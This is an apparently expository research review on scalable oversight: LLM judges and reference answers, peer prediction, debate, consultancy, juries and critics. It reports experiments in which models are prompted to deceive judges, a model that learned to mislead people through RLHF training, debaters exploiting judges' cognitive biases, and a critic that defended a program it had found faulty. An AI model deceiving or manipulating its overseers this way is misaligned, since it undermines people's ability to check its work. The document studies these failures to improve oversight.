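Suppose a judge accepts a claim only when it matches the judge's own answer. The judge correctly answers 60% of the questions the stronger model gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, and when both are wrong, they give the same answer a quarter of the time. The judge then rejects 40% of correct claims and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If every question has only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match, so the judge accepts 40% of wrong claims. Every correct claim it rejects is one where the stronger model has the right answer and the judge does not.

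Real judges follow this pattern only loosely. Kumar and colleagues' blind judge did reject more correct answers when it could see the question. But *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* cites work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) in which judges without a reference answer tended to accept wrong answers.

### Grading with and without knowing the answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how a judge's grading depends on its ability to answer the question. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease that began in April 2023 affects that year's accounts. The payments total $21,000, so the expense is $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months from April to December, even though the company had paid only $3,000 by the end of the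 year. A judge that confused the expense with the payment would mark the correct answer wrong.

The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the benchmark's reference answers, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or had invalid reasoning, so the researchers corrected them first. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. Six models then answered all 200 questions, and experts marked each answer three times. Five of the six models also served as judges. The table shows how well these five agreed with the experts when grading one answer at a time (Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance agreement).

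| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, expert's reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge did worse on questions it had answered wrongly, and most were close to chance. These questions may simply be harder to grade. But the same judges graded the same answers well once they had an expert's reference, so what they lacked was mainly the answer. (κ also depends on how many of the answers are right, so it is safer to compare figures within the "could answer" or "could not answer" columns than across them.)

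Giving a weaker judge a reference helped more than switching to a better judge. Over all the questions, the small Qwen model with an expert's reference reached a κ of 0.63, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without one.

The reference answer has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, and combined the results for all five judges.

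| Reference | Agreement with experts (κ) |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked by experts | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert's reference edited to contain an error | 0.21 |

The edited references harmed the grading so much because the judges mostly followed them and failed correct answers. These failures came from following the prompt, which stated that the reference was always correct, rather than from poor grading. GPT-4o sometimes overruled a wrong reference and passed a correct answer. Lee and colleagues counted this same behaviour as an error in their swapped-reference test.

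All the judges were also more likely to pass a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, particularly with no reference or with their own answer as the reference. Researchers call this self-preference and often treat it as a bias towards a familiar style. The two-by-two table predicts some self-preference even without that bias, because a judge that repeats its mistake when grading will agree with the wrong answer.

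In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested on a larger scale how much a reference answer helps a judge. They collected 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and had at least two people check every label. Since half the answers are correct, accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

| Judge | With reference answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |
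| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |

Eleven of the twelve judges that Yan and colleagues tested this way scored between 5.6 and 19 points lower without the reference. The exception was the smallest model, which scored below chance either way. Using a larger model made up for little of the loss, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reference beat the 235-billion-parameter one without it by almost 12 points. Yan and colleagues did not record which questions each judge could answer, so their results don't show why the reference helped.

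Even with a reference answer, judges sometimes rejected correct answers that listed the values in a different order or left an equivalent formula unsimplified. Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five good judges had split three to two. Only 291 of these answers were correct, which the researchers attribute to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers. A judge that rejected every answer would score 70.9% on this set. GPT-4o scored 72.6% and Llama 3.3 70B 54.7%, while the best judges reached 87.9%.

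### How closely answering and judging are linked

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a weaker link. Eleven judges graded answers from three models, most of them weaker than the judges, whereas in scalable oversight the judge is the weaker model. The largest part of the test was 1,400 questions from MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects.

Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% when judging answers to questions it could answer itself, and 33% on the rest. This gap may overstate the link between answering and judging, because F1 for correct answers depends heavily on how many answers are correct. A judge that passed every answer would score 89% if 80% of them were correct and 33% if only 20% were. Fewer of the answers were probably correct on questions a strong judge could not answer, since most of the weaker models had probably failed those questions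 too.

Lin and colleagues therefore separated the effect of the judge's knowledge from that of the answer being graded. For each question, let G be 1 if the judge's own answer is right, J be 1 if its verdict is right, and A be 1 if the graded answer is right. The partial correlation measures how closely G and J are related once A is held fixed:

r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]

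On three representative datasets, this value was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5. Whether the answer was right mattered more, because the judges tended to pass everything. On MMLU Pro, the share of answers they passed was 11 to 22 points higher than the share that were correct.

Even a judge that only compared answers would not reach a correlation of 1 on multiple-choice questions, because when it and the other model choose different wrong options, it correctly rejects the other model's answer even though its own is wrong. Still, the bias towards passing shows that these judges were not only comparing answers. They were instructed to solve the problem independently before giving a verdict, but they could already see the answer under review, and it seems to have influenced them.

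### Using the judge's own answer as the reference

Lin and colleagues tested a remedy in which the judge answers the question before seeing the claim, then receives its own answer as the reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. The judges improved most at catching wrong answers to questions they could answer themselves. On MMLU Pro, their F1 scores in these cases rose from a range of 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97.

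When the judge's own answer was wrong, its grading got worse. Overall, the method helped on MMLU Pro only for judges that could answer more than about half the questions. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets.

Krumdick and colleagues tried the same method, and their results show the gains and losses for each judge. In this version of their test, the judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer. The figures are again values of κ.

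| Judge | Own answer right: no reference | Own answer right: used as reference | Own answer wrong: no reference | Own answer wrong: used as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The losses are less certain than the gains. Most are within the margins of error. When the judges graded single answers, Llama and Qwen did somewhat better with their own wrong answer as the reference. The prompt also described the reference answer as always correct, which may have increased the losses.

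The method makes a weak judge more reliable on questions it can already answer, but people want a stronger model's help with questions the judge can't answer. The method could still help catch a stronger model's careless or dishonest answers to easy questions.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Peer prediction scores a model's answer without asking the weak model whether it is correct. Economists developed the method to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen applied it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (ICLR 2026). Several models answer the same question, and a weak model estimates how likely each answer is, before and after reading another model's answer. The paper calls the weak model an expert, but "predictor" describes its job better. An answer scores highly if reading it helps the predictor anticipate the other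 answers.

If Aₛ is the answer being scored, Aₜ is another model's answer and Pⱼ is the probability given by predictor j, the score is

Sₛ = Σₜ Σⱼ [log Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pⱼ(Aₜ)]

Suppose two models, A and B, are asked whether a bridge design will hold its load. The predictor has no engineering knowledge, so it starts by giving "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each. But it can use the fact that honest models agree on such questions 80% of the time, so if A answers "yes", it raises its probability that B will answer "yes" to 0.8. A then scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if B answers "yes" and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 if B answers "no".

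As long as B is honest, A's average score depends on its policy:

| What A does | A's average score |
|---|---|
| Reports its real answer | 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × (−0.92) = 0.19 |
| Gives an answer that reveals nothing | 0 |
| Reports the opposite of its real answer | 0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × (−0.92) = −0.64 |

Honest answers score highest, even though the predictor never finds out whether the bridge will hold. The scores are relative, so they can rank two models or two answers, but they don't establish that a particular claim is true.

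### What the guarantee assumes

Qiu and colleagues take a theorem from earlier work that assumes all the models and predictors share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Under this assumption, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can raise its expected score by lying while the others stay honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score.

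Different models don't have identical beliefs, so Qiu and colleagues proved a second theorem. It requires the beliefs of the n models and m predictors to be independent draws from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with probability 1 − δ, if

m, n ≥ [16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |𝒜|/δ]

Here ε is the most a model could gain by lying, and |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how much one answer can change the probability of another, and L₀ limits how much any two models' beliefs can differ.

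For a question with four options, the formula gives about 70 models and 70 predictors, with δ at 0.05 and a very loose ε equal to I₀ + L₀. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, it gives almost 80,000 of each. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller groups may work, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments, such as the main training experiment, which used four models and one predictor.

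### Results against ordinary judging

To test resistance to deception, Qiu and colleagues prompted copies of the same model to answer either honestly or deceptively, then measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. Ordinary judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the models were over 100 times the predictor's size. The trend was similar for a model that was not prompted to deceive but had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

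Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so a witness's testimony changes little. A juror who finds the question too hard has to rely on the testimony, so an honest witness helps a lot, a dishonest one does a lot of damage, and the difference between the two witnesses' scores grows.

The trend has exceptions. When the models under test were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 79% of questions with a 360-million-parameter predictor and on 80% with a 500-million-parameter one. It did so on 44% of questions, worse than chance, with a 3-billion-parameter predictor, but on 74% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

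Detecting deception is also easier than detecting mistakes. In another test, Qiu and colleagues correlated the scores with whether each answer was correct:

| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction worked better than ordinary judging with small models but worse with large ones. The 7-billion-parameter judge had the highest correlation, while a predictor of the same size tended to give correct answers lower scores than incorrect ones. All these correlations are low, partly because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. Even so, the table supports using peer prediction only when the available judge is very weak.

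The scores also worked as a training signal. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. It recovered less when trained on the verdicts of an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters.

### When the models share an error

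The guarantee applies when only one model lies. In the bridge example, if A and B both reverse their answers, they still agree 80% of the time, and A still averages 0.19. Qiu and colleagues tested this with groups of four models. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

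Models can produce the same effect without colluding. If they all learned the same misconception from similar training data, an answer that repeats it will predict the other answers well, and a lone correct answer may score badly. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed model can still help the predictor, just as someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. But the predictor must then infer the common mistake from the correct answer, which may be too hard for a very small model.

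They also showed that the method still worked with models from different families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, so it does more than reward agreement with an honest majority. However, these tests used deliberate deception, which is a different problem from an honest mistake that most of the models share. The results by subject give some reason for concern about shared mistakes. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematics topics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models mostly rely on remembered facts. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics, but shared misconceptions could also contribute.

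In studies of AI judges, different models often make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one judge had made in grading answers to health questions. Three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Adding votes from the same model also helped little in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), where increasing a jury of identical small models from one vote to five raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Both studies measured errors in grading rather than in answering, but if models give the same wrong answers as often, peer prediction will reward some of the mistakes it is supposed to expose.

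## Whether argument corrects a judge's wrong belief

In debate and consultancy, unlike in peer prediction, the judge gives a verdict, and it often has an opinion about the claim before it reads any argument. The arguments have to correct a wrong opinion without changing a correct one.

### Counting changes of mind

Accuracy after a debate reflects both what the judge learned from the arguments and what it already believed. A judge that scores 80% may have learned a great deal, or it may have scored 90% before the debate. Kenton and colleagues' comparison with a judge that answers alone gives the net effect of a debate, which is the number of beliefs that went from wrong to right (corrections) minus the number that went from right to wrong (losses). To count corrections and losses separately, researchers have to record the judge's belief about each claim before and after the arguments.

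Suppose a judge is right about 60 of 100 claims before reading the arguments and 70 afterwards. It may have corrected 10 of its 40 wrong beliefs and kept all the right ones. Or it may have corrected 35 wrong beliefs and abandoned 25 right ones. A dishonest model could exploit a judge that changes its mind so easily in both directions.

If p is the judge's accuracy beforehand, c the share of wrong beliefs it corrects and l the share of right beliefs it loses, its accuracy afterwards is

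p(1 − l) + (1 − p)c

Suppose a judge is right with probability p before a debate, and the debate corrects a wrong judge with probability c and misleads a right one with probability l. The judge's accuracy after the debate is p(1 − l) + (1 − p)c, which is higher than p only when p is below c / (c + l). A debate with the same c and l can therefore raise the accuracy of a judge that starts at 40% and lower the accuracy of one that starts at 90%.

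### What debate does for human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues recorded the beliefs of people and eight language models in this way. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as exoplanets and the 3D printing of organs, and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements on each. Each statement fits a general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also think that in the 1970s the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight. The true statement in that pair is that the country banned such flights.

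Claude Opus 4.5 played both the debaters and the consultant, and had no documents that the judge lacked. The researchers analysed 507 human decisions across five experiments. About half of the people held a correct general belief, and the rest held a wrong one. Debate raised accuracy on the specific statements from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Consultancy did not change accuracy significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

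Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, earlier ran a similar experiment with 121 claims about COVID-19. Their 68 judges were people, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o made the arguments and could cite reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

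The percentages in the two papers are detailed enough to work out both movements:

| Study and method | Wrong beliefs corrected | Right beliefs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

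In neither study did debate correct a larger share of wrong beliefs than consultancy did. Its advantage was that people lost far fewer right ones. The consultancy sessions in the COVID-19 study suggest why. When the consultant argued for the truth, 75% of the judges who had been wrong changed their minds. When it argued for a falsehood, 51% of those who had been right changed theirs. In a debate, somebody answers the false argument. (The losses would probably be smaller in open consultancy.)

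Rahman and colleagues classed people as mainstream or sceptical, and both groups started with almost the same accuracy (64% and 62% in the debate sessions). A person's general view therefore gave little indication of whether they were right about a particular claim. For example, someone who believes that masks work can still misjudge whether cloth masks work as well as surgical ones. The mainstream group was about 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For the sceptical group, the difference was 5 points and not significant.

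The general belief mattered more in Carro and colleagues' study. In the debate experiment, people with the right general belief were initially correct on 62% of the specific statements, and people with the wrong one on 20%. Debate raised the second group's accuracy to 44%, still below chance. Part of that rise may come from guessing, since average confidence before the debate was only 58 out of 100, and a person who guesses again corrects half of their wrong answers without learning anything.

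The researchers also tested whether people had learned about the topic as a whole. After the debate, they asked a separate group about a different statement on the same topic. This group scored 58.4%, which was not significantly different from chance.

Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

### Model judges start from a different place

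The models already knew much of the material. The table shows how debate affected the five judges from commercial developers when the researchers did not assign them a belief.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong beliefs corrected | Right beliefs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
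| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

Only GPT-5.2's change is statistically significant (p = .044). Claude's fall is just short of significance (p = .068). Claude also fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy (p = .041).

These results are less discouraging than the paper's title suggests. Human judges corrected 35% of their wrong beliefs and gave up 11% of their right ones. At those rates, debate raises accuracy only for a judge that starts below about 77%. All five models started above that, so human judges with the same starting accuracy would have become less accurate at those rates. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up right beliefs at the same rate as people did, but it started with many more of them. GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models corrected a larger share of their wrong beliefs than people did.

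The comparison is rough because the models had few wrong beliefs to correct. They also judged each debate twice, once with the arguments in each order, so the counts include only about half as many separate claims. The claims a model gets wrong may also be harder than those that puzzle a layperson, or their answers in the key may be wrong, since no domain expert checked the statements.

The three small open-weight models did worse with debate. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 68.2% to 58.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B, though only Gemma's fall is statistically significant. Much of the drop came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right in 83.3% of debates when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second, and Gemma in 67.7% and 27.3%. Debate therefore raised Llama's accuracy only when the true side came first. Claude Sonnet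 4 showed no significant order effect in the version of the test that compared the two orders.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate. In their explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to Claude Opus 4.5 in ability to benefit much from its arguments, and the small models were too weak to evaluate them. The researchers call this explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly.

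They also suggest that debate helps more by supplying missing information than by changing an existing belief. It supplied such information in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where the stories were hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* likewise found no benefit from debate on code and logic tasks when the critic had no advantage over the judge.

### Judges that were told what to believe

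To study how models correct wrong beliefs, Carro and colleagues put a true or false general belief into each judge's instructions and told it to respond "authentically from this perspective". Before the debate, the five commercial models given a false belief chose the matching false statement 82–96% of the time.

| Judge | Given a true belief: before → after | Given a false belief: before → after |
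|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate corrected a noticeable share of the false beliefs only for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made GPT-5.2 and Claude more likely to give the answer that matched their instructions, whether that answer was true or false. Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when its belief was false. This pattern would be expected if Claude tended to agree with whoever was speaking.

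These figures are hard to interpret because a judge that sticks to its assigned belief may simply be following its instructions well. GPT-5.2, for example, gained the most from debate when it could use its own knowledge and lost the most when it had a false belief to defend. After the debate, the prompt told judges to rely on their stated belief and the arguments, to ignore their general knowledge, and to change their view only if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The researchers had also required each debater to argue from one of the two general beliefs, so every judge read a coherent case for the belief in its instructions. In the supersonic debate, the debater on the false side argues that a government cannot ban something that does not exist. That is a good argument if the judge accepts the premise, as its instructions told it to. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions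 may conflict.

The researchers also tried persona capping on the open-weight models, which keeps a model's internal activations within a range typical of a chosen character, such as an astronomer or a person afraid of flying. Capping alone produced the intended belief 58% of the time, compared with 76% for written instructions and 79% for capping, instructions and a described persona together. It also damaged Gemma's knowledge. Gemma started at 62% when capping was meant to give it a true belief, compared with 72% with no intervention. Debate did not significantly improve any of the three models under any of these methods.

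Rahman and colleagues got better results from judges with assigned beliefs. They gave GPT-4o personas that matched the demographics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and it was right after 78.5% of debates in which the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% of those in which they didn't. People were right after 70.1%, GPT-4o without a persona after 69.8%, and Qwen 2.5 7B after 70.7%. The researchers take this as a sign that judges with personas could help supervise frontier models. But these figures are for accuracy after the debate, so they don't show whether the personas made GPT-4o better at correcting its beliefs or only made its initial beliefs more accurate. The debaters also had reference sources, so the experiment partly tests an information gap.

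### When checking strengthens a wrong belief

In ordinary use, a judge usually sees the stronger model's answer before checking it, and the answer can create a belief. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects people. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

One study gave 106 people 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each person first estimated the probability that each of two answers was correct, then saw GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

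GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. People who had its suggestions were right on 73%, and people who didn't were right on 74%, so weeks of research did about as well as accepting all of GPT-4's answers without checking them. On average, research raised people's confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer.

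Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search finds no contradiction, so the rise alone does not prove bias. How large an increase is reasonable depends on how likely the search was to find a contradiction if there was one. These searches were not very likely to find one. For the items GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested questions would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

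Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an early success for scalable oversight, a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues. That study had found that people who could talk to a language model did better on difficult questions than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues found that, on the factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered wrongly (4.5 on average against 5.6), and accuracy was highest when participants had not talked to it at all. This suggests that many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

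That strategy can look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time on the others. Together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%, but the person has caught none of the model's mistakes on the questions they could not answer. The gain disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation, because hard questions also lead to longer conversations. The correlation did not appear in the reading-comprehension part of the data, where people had no time to read the whole story and so rarely knew the answer.

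Debaters can also influence a verdict without changing the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used more jargon, more words, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to anchor the judge. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong, though no single technique had a significant effect. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges, so this result may overstate the techniques' general effect. The order of speakers mattered more. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so order affects human judges as well as small models.

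### Juries

If one judge has a wrong belief, other judges might outvote it. Carro and colleagues cite Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), who warn that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors and suggest diverse juries as a possible defence.

Suppose three judges are each right about 70% of claims and make their errors independently. The majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), so it is right 78.4% of the time. If the three always make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one judge. If they share a verdict on 95% of claims and decide independently on the rest, the majority is right 70.4% of the time.

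Taking a majority vote among independent judges can also make an error more likely. If three judges each have a 60% chance of getting a claim wrong, the majority has a 64.8% chance of getting it wrong.

Copies of one model often make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated the correlation between the errors of identical Qwen3 judges at 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 means that they always err together. For MiniMax models it was 0.66 to 0.71. Predictions that assumed independent errors typically differed from the jury's real accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points, and correcting for the correlation reduced this gap to less than one point. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than predicted under the assumption of independent errors. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that the effect of adding judges depended on the task and on how closely their scores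 were correlated. Choosing judges separately for each item worked better than keeping a fixed jury.

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. In one human experiment, they reconstructed votes by grouping people who had read the same debate separately and counting their answers. In the other, participants discussed the debate in a chat room. The researchers told the model judges which belief to hold, and one more judge held the majority belief than the minority one.

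| Jury | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Three people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Two to four people, discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
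| Three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, discussion until they agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven Claude Sonnet 4 judges, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges from a mix of five models, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Both kinds of human vote improved significantly, by about 19 points. Most of that gain probably came from the debate rather than the voting, because about 61% of individuals in the debate and discussion experiments were already right after the debate. Discussion raised people's confidence from 66 to 71 but did not make them more accurate.

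The Claude votes stay near 50% accuracy largely by design. When two of the three judges had the true belief, the majority was right after 95.5% of debates, and when two had the false one, after 12.1%. The vote mostly returned the belief that the researchers had given to the majority, so it rarely corrected an error that most of the judges shared. The average of the two figures is therefore a poor measure of how well voting works for judges with beliefs of their own. Seven judges did not do significantly better than three.

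Discussion moved the Claude judges toward the majority's answer. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for the majority. When the judges had to reach agreement, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges were no more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one. In the three-judge panels, they abandoned right answers 26% of the time and wrong answers 18% of the time, though this difference was not significant. Weighting answers by confidence is not a dependable remedy for models either, because Claude's confidence depended more on whether an answer matched its instructions than on whether it was right.

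Mixed panels did better, and in those with seven judges, discussion raised accuracy by 6 points (p = .006). Judges in the minority were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. The judges in these panels differed in demographic persona as well as in model, so it is unclear which difference helped. They had also adopted the false beliefs less fully than the Claude judges, which would make them easier to correct. The researchers did not test whether mixed panels would do as well by voting without discussion, which would keep judges from pressuring one another to conform.

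## What a critic adds to the judge's verdict

A critic gives a single judge something specific to check. After a stronger model answers a question, the critic examines the answer and either reports a fault or agrees. The judge reads the answer and the critic's response before giving its verdict. A jury instead puts the same claim to more judges, which often share the first judge's mistake.

A critique can help the judge because a fault is often much smaller than the solution that contains it. To confirm that a program works on every valid input, the judge usually has to understand the whole method. If a critic points out one input on which the program fails, the judge can prove it wrong just by tracing it on that input and knowing what the output should be. A critic that finds no fault, however, has not shown that there is none. The critique also helps only if the fault is easy to check once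 found, which is more often true of faults in a program than of faults in a research plan's assumptions.

### What judges did with three critiques

One task in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is to write a program that reads two numbers, n and s, and builds a family tree of n members. Each member's subtree is that member plus all its descendants, and the sizes of all the subtrees must add up to s. If no such tree exists, the program must print "No". The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, so with three members it is 5, when one parent has two children (3 + 1 + 1). The submitted program rejected only sums below n, so for n = 3 and s = 3 it printed "Yes" and a tree whose sizes add up to 5. A judge can confirm this error without understanding the rest of the program.

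When the judge saw only the program, it retraced the examples given in the task, added one trivial case and passed the program. After a debate, the same judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the output was wrong and failed the program.

The full transcript shows that the judge found its own counterexample and ruled against both models, although the paper presents this as a critic supplying a check that the judge then carries out. The critic had agreed with the program. While preparing its first speech, it worked out the 2n − 1 limit and saw that the program would fail for n = 2 and s = 2, but it defended the program anyway, citing an instruction not to abandon its position. The critic may have helped by accident, since its written assessment listed n = 2 and s = 2 as a test the program had passed, and the judge noticed the error.

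The paper's other success, on a grid puzzle, is similar. The critic pointed out that the proposed grid contained a second copy of the input, but then dismissed the objection and agreed with the answer. The judge returned to the objection, noted that each worked example had only one copy, and correctly rejected the answer.

In the paper's example of a failure, the critic found a real counterexample to a short program. The program printed 4 for the input n = 0, where the right answer is 1. The critic named that input and the right answer but misreported what the program would print. The judge then wrote a table of checks in which the program had a special case for n = 0 and printed 1. The program has no such line, but the judge passed it with 99% confidence.

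### Five pairs of models

The researchers, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. They took the trusted labels from hidden tests for the programming problems and hidden grids for the puzzles. The judge could read the whole problem and the whole answer, so it faced only a capability gap. Kenton and colleagues had found little benefit from debate in that setting.

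The critic was a copy of the model that wrote the answer. It stated whether it agreed with the answer and why, and then both copies made two rounds of speeches. Because the critic could agree, no model had to argue against an answer it thought was right. The main baseline was open consultancy.

In a later post, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, give macro-F1 scores for four versions of the procedure:

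| Task | Stronger model, judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
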